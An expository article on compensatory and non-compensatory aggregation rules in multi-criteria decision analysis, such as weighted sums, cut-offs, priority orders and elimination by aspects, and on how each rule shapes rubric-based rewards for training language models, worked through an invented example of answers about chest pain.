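# Compensatory and non-compensatory aggregation in multi-criteria decisions and in rubric rewards for AI training

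## Several criteria, one verdict: the problem and its terms

Multi-criteria decision analysis studies choices in which several objectives conflict. A council looking for a hospital site wants cheap land and short journeys for patients, but the cheapest plot is rarely the most central. The council needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns each site's results on all the criteria into a score, a ranking, or a verdict of accept or reject. These rules differ mainly in how they treat a bad result. Under a compensatory rule, a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. A non-compensatory rule does not allow this, and many rules in between allow partial compensation.

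People who train language models now face the same choice. Many write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, often with weights. A second language model, the judge, checks each response against the list. An aggregation rule then combines the judge's verdicts into a single number, the reward, and training pushes the model towards responses with higher rewards. The aggregation rule determines whether a polite and well-organised answer can get a high reward despite a dangerous omission.

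### Options, criteria and scores

An option is one of the things being compared, and a criterion is one respect in which people judge it. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British Government Analysis Function, sets options against criteria in a table called a performance matrix. Its fictional example compares six options for a crisis response and training centre on criteria such as calls handled per hour and distance to a trunk road. Analysts cannot add these figures directly, because their units differ and because a higher call rate is better while a longer distance is worse. They first convert each figure into a score for how desirable it is, on a common scale that usually runs from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1. The conversion need not be linear. In the guide's example, a rise from 80 to 100 calls per hour adds 50 points, while a rise from 180 to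 200 adds only about 10.

A criterion's weight sets how much a move from the bottom to the top of its scale counts relative to the same move on the other criteria. By convention, the weights add up to 1.

This example compares three answers that a language model might give to someone who asks about chest pain. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five criteria. The first criterion, urgent advice, is whether the answer tells the person to get medical help at once. The answers, scores and weights are invented.

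| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tone | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### Why dominance rarely settles a choice

Dominance is a way to compare options without weights. An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and nobody who accepts the criteria has a reason to prefer the dominated option. No answer in the table dominates another. Answer A is the worst of the three on urgent advice and the best on the other four criteria, while B is better than C on urgent advice but worse on the other four.

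This is the usual outcome. In the crisis-centre example, two of the six options are dominated, which leaves four. The guide warns against dropping those two immediately, because cost is not one of the criteria and a dominated option may still be cheap. The Government Analysis Function remarks that if one option dominated all the rest, someone would usually have spotted it before commissioning an analysis.

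Suppose two options differ on every one of $m$ criteria, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, independently of the others. Each option has a $1/2^m$ probability of winning on all $m$, so the chance that one dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) use this result in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* to show how quickly dominance stops distinguishing between options as criteria are added. It settles half of all pairs with two criteria, but only one in sixteen with five. Dominance is more likely when criteria tend to rise together and less likely when one tends to rise as another falls. On randomly generated test problems, Allmendinger and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of options were undominated with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

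Rubrics often use pass/fail checks, on which ties are common, and ties make dominance slightly more likely. If each response passes each check with probability one half, independently, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is $2\left[(3/4)^m - (1/2)^m\right]$ for $m$ checks. That is about 25% for seven checks and 0.6% for twenty, which is the range of rubric lengths in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited experiment on rubric training. For most pairs of responses, then, choosing the better one requires deciding how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another, or that no amount does.

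### Compensation as a rate of exchange

Economists have a measure for this, the marginal rate of substitution. Write $x_j$ for an option's score on criterion $j$ and $f$ for the rule that turns all the scores into one. The rate between criteria $j$ and $k$ is

$$\mathrm{MRS}_{jk} = \frac{\partial f/\partial x_j}{\partial f/\partial x_k},$$

which is the gain on $k$ that makes up for a small loss on $j$, per unit lost, and leaves the overall score where it was. Under a weighted sum each derivative is simply the weight, so the rate is $w_j/w_k$ at every level of the scores. With the weights in the chest-pain table, the rate between urgent advice and explanation is 0.40/0.20, or 2. A loss of 0.1 on urgent advice costs 0.2 on explanation. It costs the same whether urgent advice slips from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to nothing.

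da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, use this rate to sort aggregation rules into classes. They review ways of rolling health, income, the environment and much else into one index for a country, so the worry about one thing buying off another is a live one for them. A rule is fully compensatory if the rate is constant, as it is for the weighted sum. It is partially compensatory if a deficit can still be offset, but at a growing cost as the weak score falls. Under a non-compensatory rule no improvement elsewhere can lift the result above what the limiting criterion allows. The minimum works this way, since it gives each option the score of its worst criterion. So does a veto, where one failure blocks a favourable verdict whatever the other criteria show.

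Two options scored on two equally weighted criteria show the difference. One scores 0.5 on both, and the other scores 0.9 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean gives both options 0.5. The geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is partially compensatory, gives the balanced option 0.5 and the lopsided one 0.3. The minimum gives them 0.5 and 0.1. Under the geometric mean, the more unequal the scores are, the larger the gain on the stronger criterion needed to offset a loss on the weaker one. From 0.5 and 0.5, offsetting a loss of 0.01 on one criterion takes a gain of about 0.01 on the other. From 0.1 and 0.9, offsetting the same loss on the weaker criterion takes a gain of 0.10 on the stronger one, which raises it to the maximum score of 1.

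These classes describe a rule as applied to scores on a particular scale, so calling a rule "fully compensatory" is incomplete without naming the scale. A geometric mean is partially compensatory on ordinary scores, but its logarithm is the arithmetic mean of the scores' logarithms, so it trades log scores at a constant rate. In the call-handling example, a weighted sum trades points at a fixed rate, but the rate at which it trades calls per hour depends on how many the centre already handles.

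The mathematics also does not determine which class a decision needs. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues want substitution to be limited because they start from theories of basic human needs and the view that produced goods cannot replace natural systems. They concede that someone with other premises could reasonably drop this condition.

### Two meanings of "non-compensatory"

In the classification above, "non-compensatory" means that a weak criterion caps the result. Decision theorists also use the word in another sense, and the difference matters to anyone who wants protection against a serious failure.

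The other meaning concerns what information a comparison may use. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, gave it an exact form. Let $P(x,y)$ be the set of criteria on which option $x$ is better than option $y$, where "better" on one criterion means that the decision-maker would prefer it with all the other criteria equal. Write $x \succ y$ for an overall preference for $x$. Preferences are non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense if, for any four options,

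$$P(x,y)=P(z,w)\ \text{ and }\ P(y,x)=P(w,z)\ \Longrightarrow\ \left(x \succ y \iff z \succ w\right).$$

So if $z$ leads $w$ on exactly the criteria where $x$ leads $y$, and trails $w$ on exactly the criteria where $x$ trails $y$, both comparisons must have the same result. The size of a lead on a criterion makes no difference. The simplest rule of this kind is a majority count, in which the option that is better on more criteria wins. Outranking methods, which also compare options in pairs, use part of this idea.

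Despite its name, the definition allows several minor advantages to overcome one important disadvantage. Fishburn points out that criterion 1 may outweigh criterion 2 and also outweigh criterion 3, yet lose to the two of them together. The definition does exclude any adjustment for how large the advantages and the disadvantage are.

Ordinal non-compensation, as one may call Fishburn's sense, therefore does not imply a cap. Suppose one option scores 0.0, 0.6 and 0.6 on three criteria and a rival scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. A majority count picks the first option, two criteria to one, although that option fails completely on the first criterion. The minimum picks the rival, and so does a plain sum, by 1.9 to 1.2. The majority count is non-compensatory by the strict definition, yet it picks an option that the fully compensatory sum rejects, because the sum includes the size of the failure. Da Silva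 Vieira and colleagues make the same point about country rankings, where a country that does very badly on a single indicator can still win most of its pairwise comparisons.

The implication fails in the other direction too. Suppose one option scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two criteria, and another scores 0.5 and 0.4. The minimum favours the second, by 0.4 to 0.2. If both options' scores on the first criterion rise by 0.4, each option still leads on the same criterion as before, but the minimum now favours the first, by 0.6 to 0.4. Fishburn's condition forbids such a reversal. *An introduction to Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement with application to Noncompensatory Preferences* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) lists the minimum among rules that are "intuitively" non-compensatory but fall outside its formal theory. It puts the conjunctive rule, which accepts an option only if it reaches a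 required level on every criterion, in the same group. Both rules violate independence, the requirement that criteria on which two options tie should not influence which of them wins. Under the minimum, for example, a lead of 0.9 to 0.5 on one criterion determines the winner if both options score 1.0 on the other, but has no effect if both score 0.2.

Even within the ordinal sense, the boundary is disputed. *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* gives four versions of the definition, which differ in how they handle ties. The paper apparently aimed to order aggregation rules by how compensatory they are, a goal that a reviewer judged "far from being attained". Bouyssou and Pirlot object that Fishburn's version is too narrow. Under a weighted majority rule in which the winning side must lead by some margin, a criterion whose weight is smaller than the margin can never decide a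 comparison by itself. Fishburn's definition therefore treats it as favouring neither option, although it may still change the result when the other criteria are closely balanced. Bouyssou and Pirlot propose a looser definition that admits such rules, and they measure the degree of compensation by how many sizes of difference a rule distinguishes on a criterion. A strictly ordinal rule distinguishes three (ahead, level and behind), and more compensatory rules distinguish more. da Silva Vieira and colleagues reject degrees of non-compensation and treat it as a yes-or-no property. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Bouyssou and Pirlot's measure tracks sensitivity to the size of differences, which is different from a cap.

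### From a rubric to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce outputs and making those that earn a high reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a simple check, such as whether the answer matches a reference or the code passes its tests. There is no such check for medical advice, and rubrics are one way to supply the reward instead.

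The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues show the usual loop. For each prompt, the policy (the model in training) writes 16 different responses. A judge, in their case GPT-4o-mini, decides for each response whether it meets each criterion of a rubric written for that prompt. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 when response $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is the normalised weighted sum

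$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

If all the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length, but does not change the ranking of two responses to the same prompt. The formula also works with scores between 0 and 1 instead of pass/fail verdicts, as in the chest-pain table. With a single criterion, it reduces to the right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics and coding, where compensation cannot arise.

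An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then updates the policy by comparing each response's reward with the average for the group of responses to that prompt. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it. The reward is thus used to compare options, and the aggregation rule determines which responses the policy learns to produce more often.

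Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, so the judge combines the criteria by a rule that is never stated. The explicit sum remains a standard form. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, and *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines whether much smaller models can do the judging, also assumes a weighted scoring rule.

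In such a sum, meeting less important criteria can compensate for missing a more important one. Gunjal and colleagues gave their labels weights of 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important" and 0.3 for "Optional". With two essential criteria, one important and one optional, the total weight is 3.0. A response that misses one essential criterion and meets the rest earns 2.0/3.0, or about 0.67. A response that meets both essential criteria but misses the other two earns the same, so the reward gives GRPO no basis for favouring either.

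This reward satisfies Fishburn's definition. On a pass/fail check, one response can only be ahead, level or behind, and leads don't vary in size. The difference between two rewards therefore depends only on which checks each response passes and the other fails. This makes the weighted sum of pass/fail verdicts non-compensatory in the ordinal sense, even though passing other criteria can make up for failing an essential one, at a rate fixed by the weights. With graded scores like those of answers A, B and C, the sum no longer satisfies the definition, because it also depends on the size of each lead.

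## The weighted sum: how it works and what it lets pass

The weighted sum belongs to a family that decision analysts call additive value models. Let $z_j$ be an option's raw result on criterion $j$, such as a commuting time in minutes. A value function $v_j$ turns the result into a score, and the weight $w_j$ multiplies the score. The option's overall value is the total:

$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,v_j(z_j).$$

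*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) scales this total from 0 for an option that is worst on every criterion to 1 for an option that is best on every criterion.

The shape of a value function is a judgment, and one way to find it is to ask about trade-offs. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a consultant choosing an office, whose criteria include his commute and the percentage of his clients who live nearby. Starting from a 20-minute commute and 70% of clients nearby, he says a rise to 78% would make up for five more minutes of travel. Starting from 78%, he wants a rise to 88% for the same five minutes. Both rises offset the same loss, so they have the same value, although the first is 8 percentage points and the second is 10. Similar questions give more points on the curve, evenly spaced in value.

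### When adding is justified

A sum is appropriate only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that trade-offs among any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose two offices have the same rent, and the consultant prefers the first for its commute and size. He must still prefer it if both rents rise by the same amount. For three or more criteria, and under some technical assumptions, an additive model exists if and only if this condition holds. Smith and Dyer cite this result from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which set out much of the field's method. With two criteria, adding requires a further condition on how the trade-offs fit together.

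Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A weighted sum cannot represent both preferences. If both meals include beef, it adds the same amount to each total, so red wine must have a higher score than white. The same argument with fish gives white the higher score. Many authors reply that such failures nearly always come from badly chosen criteria. For the meal, adding a criterion for how well the wine suits the food would fix the problem.

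*Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual from Britain's Department for Communities and Local Government, describes a practical case, Keeney's study of blood-bank stocks. He used two criteria, the risk of lacking a patient's blood type and the amount of blood that passes its use-by date. After detailed discussions with blood-bank professionals, he concluded that preferences on the two were not independent, and he used a more complicated formula than a sum. His problem also involved uncertain outcomes, for which adding requires a stronger form of independence.

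The chest-pain answers may violate the condition too. A reassuring tone helps the reader if the answer includes advice to go to hospital. Without that advice, the same tone may persuade the reader to stay at home. A single weight can't then represent the value of tone, because it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

Even when the condition holds, an analyst can add the wrong scores. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive model exists, with the logarithms as its scores. But if an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6. The correct midpoint for the additive model is about 0.45, because this person would give up 40 of 50 years to raise quality from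 0.2 to 0.45, and the same 40 to raise it from 0.45 to 1.

The mistake can change a ranking. Leaving consumption aside, the person prefers 25 years at a quality of 0.5 to four years in perfect health, by 2.5 to 2. An analyst who builds the scores from answers like 0.6 and weights quality and length equally gets 0.54 for the longer life and 0.64 for the shorter one.

Scoring each criterion separately, a common practice, therefore requires two more assumptions. An improvement on one criterion must count as equally large whatever the levels of the others, and judgments about the size of improvements must agree with preferences between options. Smith and Dyer find that many applications rely on these assumptions without mentioning them. A judge that rates an answer's clarity by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, also relies on them.

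### The chest-pain answers

Suppose adding is justified here. With the weights from the chest-pain table, answer A has a value of 0.605, C has 0.575 and B has 0.560. A comes first although it nearly omits the urgent advice, the criterion with the largest weight. A scores 0.7 lower than B on urgent advice, which lowers its weighted total by 0.280. It gains 0.105 on completeness, 0.100 on explanation, and 0.060 each on clarity and tone, for a combined gain of 0.325. Even if A left out the urgent advice entirely, it would score 0.565 and still rank above B.

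A natural response is to raise the weight on urgent advice. Call that weight $w$, and let the other four share the remaining $1-w$ in their original proportions. The values become

$$V_A = 0.942 - 0.842w,\qquad V_B = 0.400 + 0.400w,\qquad V_C = 0.558 + 0.042w.$$

A wins if $w$ is below about 0.434, B wins if it is above about 0.442, and C wins only in between. Moving the weight from 0.40 to 0.45 reverses the ranking from A, C, B to B, C, A. Few people could justify choosing 0.40 over 0.45, so the data and the rule do not determine which answer is best.

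A higher weight also still allows compensation, but larger gains on other criteria are needed to offset a low score. At a weight of 0.45, B leads A by 0.580 to 0.563. If A's scores for explanation and clarity rose from 0.9 to 1.0, A would score 0.595 and lead again, even though it would still contain almost none of the urgent advice.

These thresholds also depend on which levels the analyst scores as 0 and 1. They can be the worst and best possible levels (global scaling) or the worst and best among the options at hand (local scaling). With local scaling, the worst of the three chest-pain answers gets 0 on each criterion and the best gets 1, and A wins up to a weight of about 0.497 instead of 0.434. At a weight of 0.45, this rescaling changes the winner from B to A.

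Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, found the same effect in an invented example with four options and four equally weighted criteria. Switching from global to local scaling swapped first and second place. They present this as a disagreement with the British manual, which holds that the choice of scaling should not affect the ranking. Both can be right, because the ranking stays the same if the analyst adjusts the weights to match the new ranges, and Martin and Mazzotta kept all four weights at 0.25.

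### When a sum stops compensating

With pass/fail criteria, a weighted sum prevents other criteria from compensating for failure on a major one only if the major criterion has more than half of the total weight. An option that passes only the major criterion then scores higher than even an option that passes all the others.

For a weighted sum to follow a full priority order, each weight must exceed the sum of all the smaller ones. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this condition. An option that passes only the first criterion scores 8, and one that passes only the other three scores 7. In a rubric with twenty criteria and whole-number weights, the largest weight must be at least 524,288. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues used do not meet this condition, since one "Important" and one "Optional" criterion together offset an "Essential" one.

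A pass mark can turn a weight into a veto more cheaply. If an option needs a total of at least $T$, and the weights add up to 1, then failing criterion $j$ rules the option out whenever

$$1 - w_j < T.$$

With the chest-pain weights, five pass/fail criteria and a pass mark of 0.70, an answer that fails on urgent advice scores at most 0.60 and cannot pass. An answer that fails only on explanation scores 0.80 and passes. At a pass mark of 0.95, every criterion is a veto, because even an answer that fails only on tone scores 0.90.

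With graded scores, the veto applies only below a certain level. An answer that scores $x_j$ on criterion $j$ can total at most $1 - w_j + w_j x_j$. If the pass mark is 0.70 and urgent advice has a weight of 0.40, any answer that scores less than 0.25 on urgent advice must fail. This excludes A, but it also excludes B and C, whose totals are lower. No pass mark on this total could reject A and accept B.

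A strict priority is also harder to achieve with graded scores, because even the smallest step on the major criterion must outweigh full marks on everything else. If the smallest step is $\delta$ and the major criterion has weight $w$, the condition is

$$w\,\delta > 1 - w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w > \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

For scores in steps of 0.1, the weight must exceed 0.909, and for steps of 0.01 it must exceed 0.990. Decimal numbers work the same way. If three criteria have whole-number scores from 0 to 9 and weights of 100, 10 and 1, the total is a three-digit number, and one more point on the first criterion always outweighs any change in the other two.

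If scores can vary continuously, no weight below 1 gives a criterion strict priority over the others, and a weight of 1 ignores the others. The usual theory of additive value has this limit because it assumes what Bouyssou and Pirlot call an Archimedean condition, that enough small equal steps on a criterion will eventually exceed any level on it. Each step is equal in value to a fixed difference on another criterion, so the condition rules out differences that no amount of the other criterion could match, and strict priority requires such differences.

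### Options that no weights select

Some good compromises cannot win under any weights. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. None dominates another, and a person who wants a tolerable result on both criteria would choose the third. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the third option always loses to at least one of the others.

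A balanced option can win only if it lies beyond the straight line between the two extreme options. An option at (0.55, 0.55) does, and it wins for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55. Answer C is only just beyond the corresponding line between A and B, so it wins only in a narrow range of weights. If C scored 0.58 on clarity instead of 0.60, it would not come first at any weight on urgent advice, as long as the other weights kept their proportions.

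Engineers meet this problem when they vary the weights to find the undominated designs. In a 2010 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, de Weck and Willcox warned that a weighted sum misses undominated designs wherever the frontier curves inwards, and that trying more finely spaced weights does not help. If the set of achievable scores has no inward curves, every undominated design is optimal for some weights. In a short list of separate options, such as three answers to one question, a compromise can be undominated and still not win under any weights.

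With a different value function, the weighted sum can select the hidden option. If the value of each score is its square root, 0.45 becomes 0.67, and 0 and 1 stay the same. With equal weights, the balanced option then wins by 0.67 to 0.50. Under the square root, the same improvement adds more value at a low score than at a high one, as it does under a geometric mean. This does not work for pass/fail criteria, because they have only two levels.

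### The case for the sum

The sum's best-known advantage is that anyone can inspect it. The Department for Communities and Local Government traces the idea to a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote to Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin thought hard choices are hard because the reasons do not all come to mind at once. He therefore listed the reasons for and against over several days, estimated their weights, and struck out groups that balanced, such as one reason for and two against. In the chest-pain example, a critic can see that A gets only 0.04 of its 0.605 from urgent advice, object to a weight, and redo the calculation.

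The sum also uses every score and gives a complete ranking. The department's manual finds non-compensatory methods weak at separating options in real applications. It recommends additive models for most government decisions, citing their well-established record, with tests of how far the ranking depends on the weights. Kujawski (2003), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, is more sceptical about the field as a whole, noting that people claim thousands of successful applications but have seldom checked how the decisions turned out. He also warns against using a compensatory rule for "musts", the requirements an option has to meet.

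A weighted sum of scores on fixed scales also prevents a third option from reversing the order of two others, because each total depends only on that option's own scores. Local scaling removes this protection, since a new option can move the ends of a scale. Kujawski's main case, the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, shows such a reversal. The official rule added up placings instead of the judges' marks, with half weight for the short programme, and the lowest total won. Before Irina Slutskaya skated her long programme, Michelle Kwan led Sarah Hughes by 2.5 to 3.0. Slutskaya then placed second in the long programme, pushing Kwan down to third. Kwan's total rose to 3.5, and Hughes won the gold medal on a tie-break with Slutskaya.

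### How well crude weights predict

The strongest evidence for simple sums comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared sums with human judgment in five studies where people or formulas used several predictors to estimate a known outcome, such as a student's later grades. He called a model "proper" if its weights were fitted to the data, usually by regression, and "improper" if they came from some cruder source. For each study, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only whether each predictor raised or lowered the estimate. They also tried equal weights. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect.

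| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

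Equal weights beat the average human judge every time, and they beat regression in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Regression did better in the study of psychiatric diagnosis, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors. The grade studies had only 90 students and 10 predictors, and Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal ones. In the study of faculty ratings, the comparison with human judges is weak because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes a later summary by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who also expects equal weights to predict new cases about as well as fitted ones.

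Dawes's explanation is that people choose and code information well but combine it badly. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. This supports breaking a judgment into criteria and combining them by an explicit rule, but it does not show that addition is the right rule for every problem.

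Dawes also describes a decision in which nobody could fit weights to an outcome. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing over which bullet its police should use. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and ballistics experts rated the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city adopted the winning bullet, which was better than the existing one on all three criteria. That dominance was enough to justify the replacement, so the weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated. The two risk criteria were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights counted much the same concern twice.

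The finding depends on the predictors being on a comparable scale, so Dawes and Corrigan standardised them all. Dawes calls equal weighting without this step nonsensical. Higher values of each predictor must also go with higher values of the outcome, whatever the values of the other predictors. This excludes cases like the wine, where the better choice depends on the food.

William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke also objected to the measure of success. They argued that correlation does not account for the harm done by particular mistakes, such as diagnosing a psychotic patient as neurotic. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, that correlation reflects rankings well, and that his critics had not specified how harmful any mistake would be. This reply is reasonable for graduate admissions but weaker where one kind of error is rare and very harmful, because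 a formula can correlate well with the outcome over thousands of cases and still fail on the few dangerous ones.

The most important limit for choosing among options concerns how the criteria vary together. Crude weights work because different weighted sums of the same predictors usually agree. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes notes that this agreement seems to hold as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated. For a correlation of $\rho$ between $X$ and $Y$, the correlation between the two sums is

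$$\frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}.$$

It is 0.93 when $\rho$ is 0.5, 0.50 when $\rho$ is −0.5, and zero when $\rho$ is −0.8. Among undominated options, $\rho$ tends to be negative. With two criteria it always is, since an option that is better on one must be worse on the other. Answers A and B trade off urgent advice against the other four criteria, and changing one weight by 0.04 is enough to reverse their order.

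## Cut-offs and priority orders

A decision-maker can compare options without deciding how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. One method is to set minimum levels and reject options that fall below them. Another is to rank the criteria by importance and choose the option that does best on the first, using each later criterion only to break ties. Both methods need less information than a weighted sum, and both can ensure that a pleasant tone never makes up for leaving out urgent advice.

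### Floors and bars

The conjunctive rule sets a floor on one or more criteria and accepts only options that reach every floor. In the chest-pain example, a floor of 0.5 on urgent advice rejects answer A, which scores 0.1, however well A does on the other criteria. A floor of 0.5 on all five criteria leaves only C, because B falls short on explanation, completeness and tone.

Cut-offs only accept or reject options, so several may pass with no way to separate them, or none may pass. Raising the floors to 0.51, for example, would reject all three answers, including C, which scores exactly 0.5 on completeness and tone. Scoring above a floor earns no extra credit, so with a floor of 0.5 on urgent advice, B's 0.8 counts the same as C's 0.6. Scoring just below a floor rejects an answer whatever its other scores. An answer with 0.49 on urgent advice and full marks on the rest fails, while an answer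 with 0.50 on all five criteria passes, even though their weighted sums under the original weights are 0.796 and 0.500.

Scoring errors matter more as the number of floors grows. If a judge correctly passes a good answer on each criterion 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the answer passes all the floors 59% of the time when there are five and only 12% of the time when there are twenty.

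The disjunctive rule accepts an option that reaches a high bar on at least one criterion. With bars at 0.9, only A passes. With bars at 0.8, B passes too. C, which is never worse than middling, fails both times. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of short-listing any job candidate who shows potential on one of several key criteria, which makes sense for an employer looking for specialists. Its manual groups this rule with the non-compensatory methods, but one strength can make up for every weakness, so the rule gives no protection against a serious failure. Adding bars also makes it more likely that a poor answer is accepted by mistake. If a poor answer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing each bar, it gets through 41% of the time with five bars and 88% of the time with twenty.

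The manual accepts floors that have an independent justification, such as a safety threshold. It warns against setting them after seeing the scores, because the choice of floor then contains a hidden judgment about which criteria matter. Such a floor would look like a neutral standard even if someone proposed it to favor one option. Someone who already prefers B could propose a floor of 0.7 on urgent advice, which only B reaches, and a supporter of C could propose 0.5 on every criterion.

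### Priority orders

The lexicographic rule picks the option that does best on the most important criterion. If several tie for best, it compares those on the next criterion, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The rule needs a ranking of the criteria but no weights or common scale, because it only compares results on the same criterion.

With urgent advice first, the order is B, C, A, the reverse of the weighted sum's order with the original weights. No gain on another criterion can offset even the smallest loss on urgent advice. An answer that scores 0.81 on urgent advice and zero on everything else beats an answer with 0.80 and full marks on the rest. When scores are finely graded, ties are rare, so the first criterion almost always decides the order alone. Pass/fail criteria produce many more ties, so the lower-ranked criteria have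 more influence.

One repair is to ignore differences too small to matter. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not fully reliable. The employer picks the brighter of two candidates only if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. These invented candidates show how the rule can go wrong.

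| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y on experience because a 3-point difference is too small to count. Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 6 points, which is enough to count, so Z beats X. The employer's preferences form a cycle, so every candidate loses to one of the others.

If the employer compares candidates in pairs and keeps the winner each time, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the job. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. Tversky also gives the standard "money pump" argument against cycles, in which someone who would pay a little to swap Y for X, Z for Y and X for Z can end up with the original option and less money. No set of scores can reproduce such choices, because if X scores higher than Y and Y scores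 higher than Z, then X must score higher than Z.

Fixed bands remove the cycle. If the employer treats scores of 120 to 123 as equal and scores of 124 to 127 as equal, Z comes first, followed by X and then Y. However, 123 and 124 now count as different, even though 120 and 123 count as equal.

Rules that allow compensation on every criterion can also produce cycles, so the cycle does not come from refusing compensation. Tversky considered rules that convert the difference between two options on each criterion into an advantage or disadvantage, then add these up. He proved that with three or more criteria, such a rule is free of cycles only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in value, which makes it an ordinary additive model. A rule that gives small differences less than their proportional share can therefore produce cycles.

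### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) combines cut-offs with chance. The model describes each option by its aspects, which are features it either has or lacks. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. This continues until one option is left.

Suppose an answer has an aspect if it scores at least 0.6 on the corresponding criterion, and the aspects have the original weights. A then has every aspect except urgent advice, B has only urgent advice, and C has urgent advice, explanation and clarity. Three things can happen at the first step:

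- With probability 0.40, the chooser selects urgent advice. A drops out, and C goes on to win, because it has B's only aspect and two more.
- With probability 0.25, the chooser selects completeness or tone, and only A is left.
- With probability 0.35, the chooser selects explanation or clarity, and B drops out. A then beats C with probability 0.25/0.65, since completeness and tone favour A and urgent advice favours C.

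Overall, C wins about 62% of the time, A about 38% and B never. The most important criterion is the most likely to come first, but an answer that fails on it can still win.

Elimination by aspects was meant to describe choices, and it handles similar options well. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* use the example of a traveller who likes Paris and Rome equally and is also offered Paris plus a dollar. The model predicts that the traveller will always choose Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris, but that the dollar will barely change the even odds between Paris and Rome. However, people whose choices fit the model may not be eliminating options. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) derives the same model by assuming that aspects have random utilities.

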